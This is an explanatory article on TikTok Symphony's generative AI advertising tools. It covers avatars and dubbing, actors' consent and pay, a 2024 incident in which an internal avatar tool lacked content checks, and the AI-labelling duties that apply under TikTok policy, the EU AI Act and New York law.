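# TikTok Symphony: ByteDance's AI advertising tools and their disclosure rules

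## What is TikTok Symphony, and how does it make an advertisement?

TikTok Symphony is a set of generative AI tools for making and adapting advertisements. TikTok, the short-video platform founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, offers it to businesses that advertise on the platform, their agencies, and creators, who build a following with their own videos. An advertiser supplies a product link, pictures or a written description, and Symphony produces a short video with a script, a voice and music. The tools can also add a digital presenter, which TikTok calls an avatar, or re-voice a finished ad in another language.

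In its June 2026 overview, TikTok (2026) divides the suite into three products. Symphony Creative Studio is the web tool where advertisers generate, edit, dub and export videos. Symphony Automation puts some of the same functions inside TikTok Ads Manager, where advertisers set up, pay for and run campaigns. The Symphony API lets companies call the tools from their own software. Anyone with a TikTok for Business account can log in to Creative Studio, though some newer features are open only to advertisers who spend enough or whom TikTok has selected.

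### History

TikTok (2024) announced Symphony at TikTok World, its annual product summit for advertisers, in a post dated 22 May 2024. Social Media Today (2024) reported that the suite largely gathered TikTok's existing AI tools into one platform. One early component, Symphony Assistant, was a chatbot that suggested ideas, found successful ads in a given industry and drafted scripts. TikTok later offered it in nine languages.

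TikTok added avatars and dubbing on 17 June 2024, announcing them in *Meet Symphony Avatars* (2024). A stock avatar is a ready-made presenter, based on footage of a paid actor, that any advertiser can use. A custom avatar reproduces a particular creator or spokesperson, for use by that person and anyone with their permission. The same announcement set up an advisory board, the Symphony Collective. Its founding members were TikTok creators and people from brands (Mondelez, American Eagle, Wendy's and the NBA) and agencies such as OMD and VaynerMedia. TikTok asked the board to offer feedback and host discussion, and mentioned no power to approve or stop anything, so Digiday's *TikTok pushes to attract SMBs* seems to overstate the board's role when it describes it as overseeing the tools. One member, the creator O'Neil Thomas, was also among the first people to have a custom avatar made.

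After a trial with a smaller group, TikTok opened Creative Studio to all advertisers on 14 November 2024, the date of its post *Announcing Symphony Creative Studio* (2024). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates Symphony's launch to 19 June 2024 and Creative Studio's general release to 13 May 2026, but TikTok's own posts show that both happened earlier. The 2026 date probably comes from a TikTok page of that date, which repeated "now generally available".

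In June 2025 TikTok moved from assembling videos to generating footage. TikTok's *Creativity at Scale* (2025) introduced tools that turn a still image or a line of text into a five-second clip, along with avatars that hold a product, model clothes or show an app on a phone. TikTok also made some of the tools available in Adobe Express, a design program, and WPP Open, the internal platform of the advertising group WPP.

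TikTok updated Symphony at a faster pace in 2026. Tubefilter (2026) reported on 16 April that Symphony had integrated ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, and TikTok (2026) listed the model as part of Creative Studio on 13 May. Symphony Agent, which plans and produces an ad from a brief, followed on 22 June, and Seedance 2.5 followed on 3 August. The most recent update, in November, brought the newest Seedance models to Symphony Agent and revised the API.

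### One advertisement, from link to campaign

Suppose a small company sells a water bottle and has no video of it. TikTok had this kind of customer in mind. Michael Fee, a product marketing manager for Symphony, told Digiday that small businesses said their biggest difficulty with the platform was not knowing where to start. Someone at the bottle company logs in to Creative Studio on a desktop computer, completes a profile and accepts TikTok's terms for generative AI.

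When Creative Studio opened, the simplest way for a seller to make an ad was to paste in a link to a website, a TikTok Shop or an Amazon storefront. Digiday reported that the seller had several videos to choose from within two minutes. According to TikTok's *Introducing Symphony Creative Studio* (2025), the software imports the product details and pictures, writes a range of scripts and sets them in different layouts, filling the gaps with stock video, images, sounds and avatars from suppliers such as Getty Images. It models the results on ads that have done well on TikTok. The process is closer to automated editing than to filming, since most of what appears on screen comes from the seller's own material or a licensed library.

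With the newer tools, a model generates the pictures too. TikTok's *How to generate videos with Symphony Creative Studio*, a help page from June 2026, gives the seller three ways to begin:

- **Text to video** works from a written description of a scene. An "Enhance" button expands a short prompt into a more detailed one. The seller can also upload a picture or a short clip, but the software only extracts a description from it, and none of its visuals reach the finished video.
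- **Image to video** animates a still, such as a product photograph, according to a written instruction about how things should move.
- **Reference to video** takes several images, clips or sound files at once and uses them as material for the new video.

The seller then picks a model and a length, starts the job and waits a few minutes. TikTok's advice on writing prompts suggests what the tool handles badly. TikTok recommends describing one scene at a time, without split screens or references to an earlier attempt, such as a request to make the logo bigger. Advertisers who want several scenes can generate them separately and join them afterwards. If a clip comes out blurry, TikTok suggests running the same prompt again before rewriting it. TikTok rejects prompts that name public figures.

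The bottle's advertisement also needs a script. The seller can write one or have the software draft it from the product's details and a preferred tone, point of view, language and duration. To have an avatar read the script, the seller follows the steps in TikTok's *How to create Avatar videos with Symphony Creative Studio*, filtering the avatar library by appearance or style, selecting a face, correcting any mispronounced words and choosing a voice. The software produces speech and captions straight away but matches the avatar's lips to the words only at export. Voiceover avatars speak more than 30 languages. To show the bottle in someone's hand, the seller can use a product avatar, which requires only a photograph of the bottle.

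Everything then goes into a timeline editor, where the seller can change the script, swap the voice, move the captions, and add music, stickers or effects. At export, Creative Studio attaches a notice that the video is AI-generated. The seller either downloads the file or sends it to TikTok Ads Manager, and TikTok runs further moderation and policy checks before the ad can appear.

A feature called Your Daily Video Generations offers new videos every day, based on what the advertiser has made before and on what is performing well on TikTok. Another, Refresh Ads, takes an ad that viewers have seen too often and gives it a new opening or different background music.

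### AI dubbing

Dubbing starts from an existing video. The software detects the spoken language, transcribes the speech, translates the transcript and produces a new version with a voice in the target language. According to TikTok's *How to Translate and dub videos with Symphony Creative Studio*, the advertiser can use either a clone of the original speaker's voice or a stock voice from TikTok's library. The advertiser can also add several languages at once and place translated subtitles over the old ones.

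Lip-sync is an optional feature that alters the speaker's mouth to fit the new words. It fails when more than one person speaks, something covers the mouth, the light is poor or there is background noise.

Before exporting, the advertiser can read the original and translated scripts side by side and fix small errors such as typos. TikTok forbids changes that would alter the message or tone, or misrepresent the speaker's views. Without that rule, an advertiser could clone a person's voice and then have it say something new. TikTok does not offer the feature to users in Texas or Illinois, citing "local restrictions".

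The number of languages has grown, though the published figures do not all describe the same tool. TikTok advertised more than ten languages and dialects in June 2024, and a year later Marketing Dive put the figure at over 15. By May 2026, according to PPC Land, the one-click Automatic Enhancements in TikTok Ads Manager could translate and dub into more than 50. That figure may not apply to Creative Studio, for which TikTok's 2026 overview lists only "multiple languages". The roughly 30 languages that TikTok advertises for avatars are a separate count, since an avatar reads a script and has no original speech to replace.

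### What Seedance changed

Dreamina Seedance, usually called Seedance, is ByteDance's own video-generation model. Version 2.0 was available in CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, a month before it came to Symphony, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Expands 'Symphony,' Offers AI Video For Brands, Creators*. Seedance is one of several models that users can choose in Creative Studio.

In 2025, Symphony's clips lasted five seconds. According to The Keyword, Seedance 2.0 raised the limit to 15 seconds, at up to 2K resolution, and generated sound together with the picture, whereas Symphony had previously added audio in a separate step. It also let advertisers guide the result with files as well as text. TikTok put the most emphasis on improved consistency, meaning that the product should stay recognisable throughout the video. This matters more in an advertisement than in most other generated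 video, because a company can't use an ad in which the label on its product changes between shots.

Seedance 2.5 doubled the maximum video length to 30 seconds and raised the number of reference files from 9 to 50, counting images, video and audio (TikTok, 2026). The 9 seems to cover only images, since The Keyword lists nine images, three video clips and three audio files for version 2.0. Advertisers can now also attach directions to particular moments in the video.

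PPC Land (2026) points out that fifteen seconds leaves little room for an opening hook, a look at the product and a call to action. Advertisers who wanted a longer ad had to generate separate clips and join them, losing some consistency at every cut. Fifty files tied to points on a timeline work much like a shot list, leaving fewer details for the model to fill in. It is hard to judge how well this works in practice because TikTok has not explained how precise the timestamps are or what happens when two references conflict. It also released no measurements or comparison samples to support its claim of sharper, more realistic images.

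Access has narrowed as the model has improved. The Keyword reported that Seedance 2.0 was open to all paying advertisers worldwide. In August, TikTok described version 2.5 as "rolling out" to selected paying advertisers in selected markets, but did not name the advertisers or the markets. Neither version accepts real people's faces as reference material. On its help page, TikTok tells advertisers who want to use real faces to choose a model other than Seedance 2.0.

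### Symphony Agent and the API

In the workflow above, the seller decides which tools to use and in what order. Symphony Agent automates those decisions. PPC Land (2026) calls it an "orchestration layer", meaning software that links the existing tools so the advertiser does not have to open each one.

The advertiser begins with a prompt, a template, a popular ad trend or a reference video, and adds product images, selling points and a target audience. The advertiser can also set constraints; TikTok's examples include "no humans" and "no medical claims". The agent then drafts a product brief, a storyboard and a finished video. If the advertiser started from a top ad trend or an uploaded reference, the agent also writes an insight report on the source's hook, storytelling and call to action. In manual mode, the advertiser reviews each stage and can type comments to revise it. Auto mode skips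 the reviews. According to TikTok's *About Symphony Agent in Symphony Creative Studio*, a 15-second video takes about five minutes, and each request can produce up to three variations.

TikTok says the agent only borrows patterns from existing ads and does not copy them. The difference between a pattern and a copy is not always clear in a 15-second video, and TikTok has not said how the software distinguishes them. Access depends on how much the linked Ads Manager account spends, but the help page does not list a threshold.

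The agent can help advertisers find human presenters as well as replace them. According to TikTok's *Introducing Symphony Agent* (2026), it searches existing creator videos for ones that suit a brand. In TikTok One, the company's marketplace for hiring creators, it turns a campaign plan into a brief, proposes 20 creators with reasons for each, and lets the advertiser invite them in a batch.

The API is for companies that want large numbers of ads and already have their own production systems. Their software can use it to request generated videos, scripts, dubbing with lip-sync, caption removal from old footage, and speech from a library of more than 2,000 avatars. TikTok's *Symphony API* describes one customer, High Stakes, which connected the avatar tools to its own interface and, by TikTok's account, now makes over 6,000 ads in the time it once needed for about 150.

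TikTok updated the API in November 2026. *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the same release brought the 30-second limit and the 50 reference files to Symphony Agent and widened access to "AI usage tokens". The tokens suggest that TikTok now meters at least some generation in the suite, whose main tool was free when it opened in 2024.

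## Whose faces and voices do the avatars use, and who controls them?

TikTok builds Symphony's avatars from footage of real people and has obtained their consent in two ways. The actor behind a stock avatar agrees once, before any advertisement exists, and any advertiser can then write the script. Only the person depicted can create a custom avatar, and that person decides which other accounts may use it. Both arrangements cover the use of a person's face much more fully than the words the avatar will speak, which have caused most of the trouble.

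### Stock avatars

At launch, TikTok described its stock avatars as "much like stock photos", a quick and cheap way to have a product narrated (quoted in 404 Media's *TikTok Introduces AI Avatars for Ads as FTC Warns Companies Not to Do That*, 2024). The comparison fits the licence fairly well, since a model in a stock photo also signs a release once and never meets the buyers. But unlike a photo, a stock avatar recommends the product aloud with the actor's face, and viewers may take that for a testimonial.

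The advertiser controls nearly all of the performance. None of the steps on TikTok's help page for avatar videos involves the actor. The voice need not match the face, so an actor's likeness can speak a language the actor has never learned. The only remaining check is TikTok's own moderation. A rule against misrepresenting the speaker, like the one for dubbing, would do little for a stock actor, because the actor has never expressed a view about the product that could be misrepresented.

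The advertiser generally owns the finished video as well. *TikTok Symphony*, Make Influence's guide for brands, says that TikTok's help centre assigns the output to the user unless the company's generative AI terms state otherwise.

### Pay and contracts

The fullest account of the actors' side is *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (The New York Times, August 2025). Scott Jacqmein, a 52-year-old actor in Dallas who had worked in nursing, received $750 and a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area for his likeness. TikTok's tools list his avatar as "Steve", and advertisers can place it in a kitchen, living room or bathroom. Acquaintances text Jacqmein once or twice a week because they think they have seen him in an ad. The avatar has advertised an insurance marketplace, a horoscope app and a puzzle app, the last in fluent Spanish, which Jacqmein doesn't speak.

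Tracy Fetter, an artist and occasional stand-up comedian, received less than $1,000. She drove to an apartment complex in San Bruno three times with several outfits, and filmed herself at home for ten more sessions. A third performer, who asked the paper not to name him, showed documents for a $500 payment. His avatar had appeared in ads that embarrassed him, including one for a fibre supplement aimed at gay men, in which the avatar stated sexual preferences. The performers receive no royalties, though Jacqmein and others said the agency they worked with had led them to expect some.

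Rafael Villegas, a director at a Dallas talent agency, told the Times that actors without representation often earn $300 to $1,000 for commercials, and that represented actors can earn $2,500 or more on nonunion jobs. By that measure, Jacqmein's $750 would be an ordinary fee for an unrepresented actor in one commercial, but it covered as many commercials as advertisers wanted to make. Yaniv Moore, who runs Tarzo, an Israeli advertising technology company that has used the avatars, said his firm had at times paid actors only $20 to $50 to record a video, but even he was surprised that the people behind the avatars received no royalties.

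The actors dealt with Polet Production, a small Bay Area company that said it had helped make around 40 avatars from smartphone footage. TikTok said it did not work directly with Polet. If so, there was probably at least one other company between Polet and TikTok, which may help explain why the actors' recollections of the contracts differ from TikTok's description.

The performers and TikTok differ most over where the avatars could appear. The agency said it was gathering footage for a year of advertising on TikTok, and Jacqmein and another actor said the agency never mentioned ByteDance's other platforms. Most of the performers who spoke to the Times were surprised to learn that their contracts could allow the avatars to be used in CapCut. The contract did not name CapCut, but apparently covered it by allowing "third parties" to use the avatars. TikTok replied that the contracts clearly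 stated their terms. Both sides could be right, because a contract can clearly allow third parties to use someone's face without identifying them.

TikTok's terms allow advertisers to run avatar ads only on TikTok-branded platforms, but advertisers can download the videos, and Jacqmein has come across his avatar on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. On YouTube, it was promoting a "male performance" supplement, and YouTube removed the video only after he complained. The Times found several ads outside TikTok without AI labels.

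TikTok told the Times that it maintained "strict oversight" of its ad products and suppliers and ended partnerships with agencies that fell short of its standards. Better agencies might have explained the contracts properly and corrected the actors' hopes of royalties, but the actors would still have had no say over the scripts.

Jacqmein, who had no agent when he made the deal, regrets it. He wishes he had negotiated for more money or set limits on the products his avatar could promote, and he said it had been hard to understand at the time how advertisers might use his image. Fetter found it "kind of creepy" to watch her avatar, Lucy, talk about a tree-cutting service, but she expects to renew her agreement. She had assumed that someone would eventually animate her image without paying, so a small fee was "better than zero". The two seem to have accepted similar terms and differ mainly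 in how much they mind their avatars being used to promote any product. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told the Times that nobody could predict every use of a likeness, and that a performer had to be willing to appear "in most contexts".

These are the experiences of a few people recruited early on. TikTok has since added many more avatars, and later contracts may be better or worse.

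### What the law offers the actors

Fromer thought that performers who disliked how they appeared probably had little legal recourse. Two state laws might give them some. According to Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* (2025), a law firm's survey, New York and California have both made certain contracts for digital replicas unenforceable since 1 January 2025. Three conditions have to hold:

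- The replica does work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The contract lacks a "reasonably specific" description of how the replica will be used.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the negotiations.

It is unclear how this applies to a stock avatar. A court would have to decide whether "advertising on TikTok" is specific enough when the same face might advertise both horoscopes and supplements. TikTok could also argue that Steve takes no work from Jacqmein, since a business that spends $20 a day on ads would probably never have hired an actor. The agency filmed Jacqmein in 2024, before either law took effect, but New York's law concerns any "new performance" by a replica, and an advertiser arguably creates one with every script.

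In a related case, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, an AI voice company, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices after promising to use the recordings only for academic research. According to Morrison Foerster, the court dismissed most of the trademark and false advertising claims. It also dismissed some of the copyright claims, partly because copyright protects an original recording but not a new one that imitates the voice. Claims under state publicity and consumer protection law went ahead, as did a claim over Sage's original recordings. TikTok's stock actors would have a harder case, because they knew they were selling avatars for use in advertisements.

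### The CNN incident

Stock actors don't see the scripts, so they rely on TikTok's content checks to keep their faces out of harmful videos. For a few days in June 2024, one version of the tool had no such checks.

PetaPixel's *TikTok's AI Video Generator Let Avatars Recite Hitler's 'Mein Kampf'* (2024) describes CNN's finding that TikTok had accidentally posted a link to an internal version of its avatar tool. Only people with a TikTok Ads Manager account were supposed to have access, but CNN reporter Jon Sarlin got in with his personal account, and the avatars read out whatever he typed. They recited part of *Mein Kampf*, Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America" and a white supremacist slogan. They also told viewers to drink bleach and to vote on the wrong day. None of the videos had a watermark showing that AI had made them.

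TikTok called this a "technical error" that had let "an extremely small number of users" into a testing version. The Verge's *TikTok's AI tool accidentally let you put Hitler's words in a paid actor's mouth* (2024) reports that TikTok took that version down and kept the intended one online. TikTok added that it would have rejected the videos if CNN had tried to upload them. It may well have kept them off its own feed, but someone could have posted an unmarked video on another site, which TikTok does not moderate. Sarlin said the company did not answer when CNN asked how it would prevent a repeat.

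The actors' contracts presumably stayed the same throughout those few days, but TikTok's software did not always check the words. An actor has no way of knowing when such a check has failed.

### Custom avatars

The person behind a custom avatar has more control. TikTok's help page *How to generate a custom avatar with Symphony Creative Studio* (last updated July 2025) invites users to upload videos of "a person that you want to make into an avatar", but a note adds that only that person can create the avatar. They agree to the terms, verify their identity, read a script aloud on camera, and upload more videos from which the software learns their voice and body language. TikTok emails the result within one or two business days.

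The help page does not include the script's wording, but in 2024 TikTok called the first stage "verify and consent". Requiring a live recording presumably makes it harder to create an avatar from videos of someone else.

Craig Brommers, the chief marketing officer of American Eagle, made his avatar at TikTok's New York office by talking to a camera for five to seven minutes about anything he liked. He told the Times that he could then program "Craig" to say whatever he wanted. Someone who writes their own avatar's script has agreed to the message as well as the use of their likeness, but their agreement to the message is less certain once other people can use the avatar. Vietjet, a Vietnamese airline that tested the feature early, made an avatar of its brand ambassador for a multilingual campaign. In such an arrangement, the company is likely to write the script.

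To share an avatar, its owner enters the TikTok Business ID of each account that may use it. The owner can later change those permissions or delete the avatar. The owner can also view every video made with it, including those from other accounts, whereas Jacqmein has to rely on texts from his friends to learn about videos made with his likeness.

In its November 2024 announcement, TikTok said that any content featuring a custom avatar "requires prior approval from owners before public release". That would have let owners reject a single video without withdrawing the avatar. Owners can view the videos, but neither the May 2025 help page nor the July version describes a way to approve or refuse one before it runs. TikTok reissued the announcement in June 2025 without the promise or the section on custom avatars.

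The software may still include the approval step even though the instructions don't mention it. If it doesn't, an owner who objects to a video can revoke access for the account that made it or delete the avatar, but the help page doesn't state whether either action would stop an ad that is already running.

TikTok may have dropped custom avatars. Its May and June 2026 overviews of the suite list only avatars of licensed actors reading scripts and avatars that show products, though TikTok may still offer custom avatars and have stopped promoting them. It never offered them widely. TikTok first limited the brand version to a small number of beta testers, and later opened the feature to selected advertisers.

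### Regional limits

In both May and July 2025, custom avatars were not available to users in the UK, the EU, Texas or Illinois. TikTok does not appear to have announced any change since. It said it excluded the two states because of "local restrictions", without naming a law, and gave no reason for excluding the UK and the EU.

Biometric privacy law is the most likely explanation for the two states. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry, and it lets individuals sue for damages. In 2021, TikTok agreed to pay $92 million to settle a class action that included claims under the act. Texas has a similar law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

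Symphony's other limits fit this explanation. TikTok withholds dubbing, which also processes a real speaker's voice and face, from the same two states. Its help page for making videos with stock avatars lists no excluded places. An advertiser in Chicago who picks a stock avatar does not give TikTok anyone's face or voice to process.

EU and UK data protection law usually requires a company to have explicit consent or another narrow legal ground before it uses biometric data to identify someone. Animating a face might not count as identifying anyone, though the identity check could. Neither this law nor the Illinois act seems to forbid custom avatars outright, since a company can ask for consent, as TikTok already did. TikTok may have decided that a feature for a few selected customers was not worth the legal risk.

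### Why Seedance refuses real faces

Making a custom avatar requires footage of a real face, but Seedance blocks such footage. In August 2026 TikTok listed this block among its measures against the unauthorised use of people's likenesses, along with moderation checks on prompts, reference files and finished videos.

The need for consent could explain both rules. Software can detect a face in an uploaded photograph, but the photograph doesn't show that the person has consented. The custom-avatar process gathers evidence of consent through the identity check and the live recording. Asking for the same proof for every face in an advertiser's reference files would be slow. TikTok has not given this explanation for the block.

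The blanket block also stops people who have permission. The owner of the water-bottle company can't upload her own face or a hired actor's to Seedance. Advertisers can still use real faces with other models in the suite. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* (2026) reported the same block on Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, where it also covered copyrighted characters, so ByteDance seems to have applied the restriction to the model rather than to advertising.

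By July 2026, TikTok was also testing a tool that lets creators find and report unauthorised AI versions of themselves (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). This could help a creator whose face someone has copied, but it would probably do little for a stock actor who dislikes an ad that uses their likeness, since the actor's contract authorises the use.

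Moore, the Tarzo executive, wondered whether companies would eventually turn to invented faces, so that "no one is selling their image". The term for such figures in New York law is "synthetic performers". Seedance's block encourages the same shift, because an advertiser who wants a person in the video has to have the model generate one. The advertiser then doesn't need to get an actor's consent or pay one.

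## How must Symphony advertisements be labelled, and do viewers see the labels?

In August 2026, TikTok listed three ways Symphony marks its videos: a visible AI-generated label, an invisible watermark, and Content Credentials, which are signed metadata based on an industry standard called C2PA. Only the label is meant for viewers. The watermark and metadata let software identify the video later, which matters most when the label is lost.

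### Who can read each mark

TikTok says that the label on its platform is a line of text that stays at the bottom of the video for the whole ad. A viewer who taps it gets a short explanation from TikTok. The app lays this text over the video, so it doesn't travel with a downloaded file. Creative Studio also puts a notice in the videos it exports. In an article carried by Publicnow, a reviewer who tried the tool in 2024 reported an "AI-generated" tag on the exported video. This notice is part of the picture, so it survives a download, but anyone with a basic editing program can crop it out or cover it.

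Anyone who has the file can read its Content Credentials. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* explains that C2PA's free Verify tool shows whether someone made or edited a video with AI on TikTok, and when, where and how. Hardly anyone will do this for an ad in their feed. The credentials are also fairly easy to lose, because they are metadata stored alongside the picture. A screen recording doesn't copy them, and some editing programs and websites discard them.

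The watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it should survive a download and perhaps some editing. TikTok says the watermark is meant to help it "identify content made with Symphony", but its August announcement included no test results and no way for outsiders to check for the mark.

If someone crops the notice out of a Symphony ad and posts the video on a site that strips metadata, only the watermark is likely to remain, and the company that can read it doesn't moderate that site.

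TikTok has also changed its description of which videos get a label. In June 2025, it said Creative Studio labelled output that met the disclosure requirements in its ad policy. By June 2026, it was saying the tool automatically labelled "all videos". Under the earlier wording, a video with little generated material, such as an old ad to which Refresh Ads had added new music, might not have needed a label. The newer promise is simpler for advertisers to follow, but it refers only to Creative Studio. TikTok's overview doesn't repeat it for Symphony Automation or the API, which customers use to make ads by the thousand.

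### TikTok's rule for ads made elsewhere

Many AI-generated ads on TikTok come from other companies' software, and for those TikTok relies heavily on the advertiser to speak up. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025), part of its advertising policy, requires disclosure when AI has generated or "significantly modified" an ad's content. The policy gives three examples:

- images, video or audio that are completely AI-generated
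- a main subject shown doing something they didn't do, such as dancing
- a main subject made to say something they didn't say, with a cloned voice

Adjusting colour or lighting, reducing noise, and removing or changing a background don't require a label. TikTok advises advertisers who are unsure to label the ad. Advertisers can use TikTok's label or add a clear disclaimer, caption, watermark or sticker. TikTok rejects or restricts ads in which it identifies undisclosed AI-generated content.

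Advertisers apply TikTok's label by turning on a toggle in TikTok Ads Manager marked "This ad contains AI-generated content". When TikTok introduced the toggle, it said it would "enable" advertisers to declare their use of AI, which Social Media Today interpreted as a new requirement. TikTok's help pages now list the AI disclaimer as mandatory.

The toggle has two gaps, both described in instructions from TikTok (2025). First, it doesn't cover Spark ads, which are built on existing TikTok posts. The policy makes no such exception, so an advertiser promoting an AI-generated post presumably has to rely on a label on the original post or put a notice in the video. Second, the toggle resets whenever someone creates a new campaign, including by duplicating an old one, even if the same ad carried the label before. Advertisers often duplicate campaigns to test audiences and budgets, so one who declared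 an ad honestly could easily run it later without a label.

Two marketing agencies reported that TikTok tightened these rules on 21 July 2026. According to Common Thread Collective's *TikTok's New AI Ad Disclosure Rules* (2026), every ad with realistic AI-generated content must now carry a label before it runs, and advertisers have 24 hours to respond to a warning. Stellar Search's *TikTok's AI ad disclosure rules are live* (2026) gives the same date and mentions penalties up to a permanent ban. The agencies may have described a real revision, but TikTok doesn't appear to have announced one, and its policy had already required disclosure since at least September 2025. Some of the penalties that Common Thread Collective lists, such as losing eligibility for the For You feed, look more like rules for ordinary posts than for paid ads.

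### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act also makes labelling a legal duty. The "provider", which develops an AI system or offers it under its own name, must add machine-readable marks to the system's output so that it can be detected as AI-generated. The "deployer", which uses the system professionally, must tell people when they are looking at a deep fake. For an ad made in Creative Studio, TikTok is the provider and the advertiser is normally the deployer.

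The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these duties apply, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. An advertiser can't rely on the watermark or metadata to meet its own duty, because people can't perceive either. A company outside the EU is covered if it directs its ads there. A brand that hires an agency and leaves all AI decisions to it is not a deployer, so the duty would fall on the agency. Platforms that only distribute other people's ads aren't deployers either, although the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, as Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes. TikTok therefore has a provider's duties for a Symphony ad, but not for an ad that someone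 made with another company's tool and uploaded.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms. Creative Studio had been available since 2024, so TikTok could use the extra four months, which are now over. Seedance 2.5 arrived on 3 August, too late for the extension if an upgraded model counts as a new system. Advertisers had no extension for labelling deep fakes, but they don't have to label ones they generated before August.

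Some legal commentary mentions a third date, 2 February 2027. It was once the proposed end of the providers' extension, according to Mondaq's *Code of practice on transparency of AI generated content*, but the EU chose December instead. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ gives it as the date by which watermarks should work across different companies' systems under a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's summary of the legal deadlines lists only the August and December dates.

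That code is the closest thing to a technical standard for Symphony's hidden marks. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique currently meets the Act's requirements for most content that can spread online. Companies that sign the code must therefore combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. On paper, Symphony already does this. But signatories must also provide a way to detect the marks, and a watermark that only TikTok can check would be hard to reconcile with the code's aim of letting outsiders identify AI-generated content.

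TikTok isn't bound by the code. Neither TikTok nor ByteDance was among the 266 signatories that the European Commission (2026) listed on 18 November, although Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, as had Getty Images, one of Symphony's suppliers. Companies can legally decline to sign, but according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), those that do must show that they comply by other means and may get more requests for information from regulators.

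*When marketing meets GenAI* (2026), a guide for advertisers by the law firm Bird & Bird, summarises the code's requirements for visible labels. A label should include the letters "AI", appear at the start of a video, stand out against any background and, where possible, reappear at intervals. TikTok's label stays on screen throughout, which should satisfy the timing requirements. It is less clear whether a line of small text among captions, buttons and a product link is distinct enough. The Commission's test is whether people can easily miss the label under normal conditions, and TikTok's help pages give no figures on how many viewers notice it.

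### New York's synthetic performer law

New York's law, in force since 9 June 2026, is much narrower. It covers "synthetic performers", which are figures made or altered with generative AI or other software to give the impression of a human performance, and which are not recognisable as any identifiable real performer. Anyone who produces or creates an ad containing one must disclose this conspicuously in the ad if they actually know about it, as someone who picked an avatar from a menu almost certainly would.

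The law exempts audio-only ads and ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech. It also exempts ads for films, television programmes, video games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the ad as it does in the work. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These sums are small for a large advertiser, unless the state counts each of several hundred variations of an ad as a separate violation.

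### One bottle, three presenters

Suppose the water-bottle company from earlier makes three versions of its ad in Creative Studio and runs them on TikTok in New York and Spain. In the first, a stock avatar of a real actor recommends the bottle. In the second, a fictional hiker generated by Seedance drinks from it. The third uses real footage of the company's spokesperson, dubbed from English into Spanish.

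| Presenter | TikTok's rule | EU Article 50 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock avatar of a real actor | Label | Label | Unsettled |
| Person invented by Seedance | Label | Label, on the Commission's reading | Disclose |
| Real spokesperson, dubbed | Label | Probably label if the software clones the voice or alters the lips | Probably exempt |

TikTok's rule is the easiest to apply. All three ads contain video or audio generated entirely by AI, and Creative Studio labels them automatically. The rule covers the dub because its Spanish audio is entirely synthetic, although the dub is a slightly odd fit for the policy's third example, since the spokesperson did say those things in English.

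Under EU law, the stock avatar is fairly clearly a deep fake, because it closely resembles a living person and viewers could believe that he really stood in a kitchen and praised the bottle. The Act has a lighter disclosure rule for evidently creative or fictional works, but few sales pitches will qualify. Bird & Bird notes that the Commission excludes from this rule a teleshopping-style video with simulated people and a video in which a synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product.

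It is less certain that the invented hiker counts as a deep fake, because the Act defines a deep fake as resembling "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, and the hiker doesn't exist. The Commission interprets this to include anyone who "can plausibly exist", and it lists realistic AI-generated avatars among the persons covered, because a convincing fake person can mislead viewers as well as a copy of a real one can. This stretches the meaning of "existing" a long way, and an advertiser facing a large fine could reasonably challenge it in court, but for now the sensible course is to label the ad.

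The bottle could also make the ad a deep fake. The Commission counts as deep fakes AI-generated images that make a product look better than it really is, but not images of a real product placed against a generated background, as long as the result doesn't mislead. If Seedance gave the bottle a nicer finish than the one customers receive, the company would have to label the ad even if no person appeared in it. The label might not make the ad legal, because consumer law separately prohibits misleading ads.

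None of the Commission's examples of deep fakes is a dubbed ad. If an ad is dubbed into Spanish with a cloned voice and altered lip movements, it gives the false impression that the spokesperson speaks Spanish, so the video isn't authentic even if the translation is accurate. The case for a label is weaker when the company uses a stock voice and doesn't alter the lip movements, because audiences are used to dubbed films and may not assume that the voice belongs to the person on screen.

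New York's law almost reverses this order. The invented hiker is exactly the kind of figure the legislature meant to cover. The dubbed spokesperson falls outside the law because she is an identifiable person and because translation is exempt, although someone might argue that changing the shape of her mouth is more than translation. The stock avatar is harder to classify. Scott Jacqmein's acquaintances recognise him in ads for products he has never discussed, which suggests that "Steve" is recognisable as an identifiable performer and so not synthetic. But most New Yorkers have no idea who he is. Nearly every stock avatar needs a disclosure if the law means recognisable to the general public, but almost none does if recognition by people who know the actor is enough. The second reading would be strange, because an advertiser would have to tell viewers that an invented person is artificial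 but not that a real man never said the words in the ad.

It is also unclear whether TikTok's label satisfies New York's law even for the hiker. The law requires an ad to disclose that it contains a synthetic performer. "AI-generated" could refer to the music, the background or the whole video, so viewers might not realize that the person is invented. Google warns advertisers in *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) that using its AI label setting doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulation. TikTok's advertisers would be wise to assume the same of TikTok's label, and they could easily add a few words about the performer to the video.

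### Ads that ran without labels

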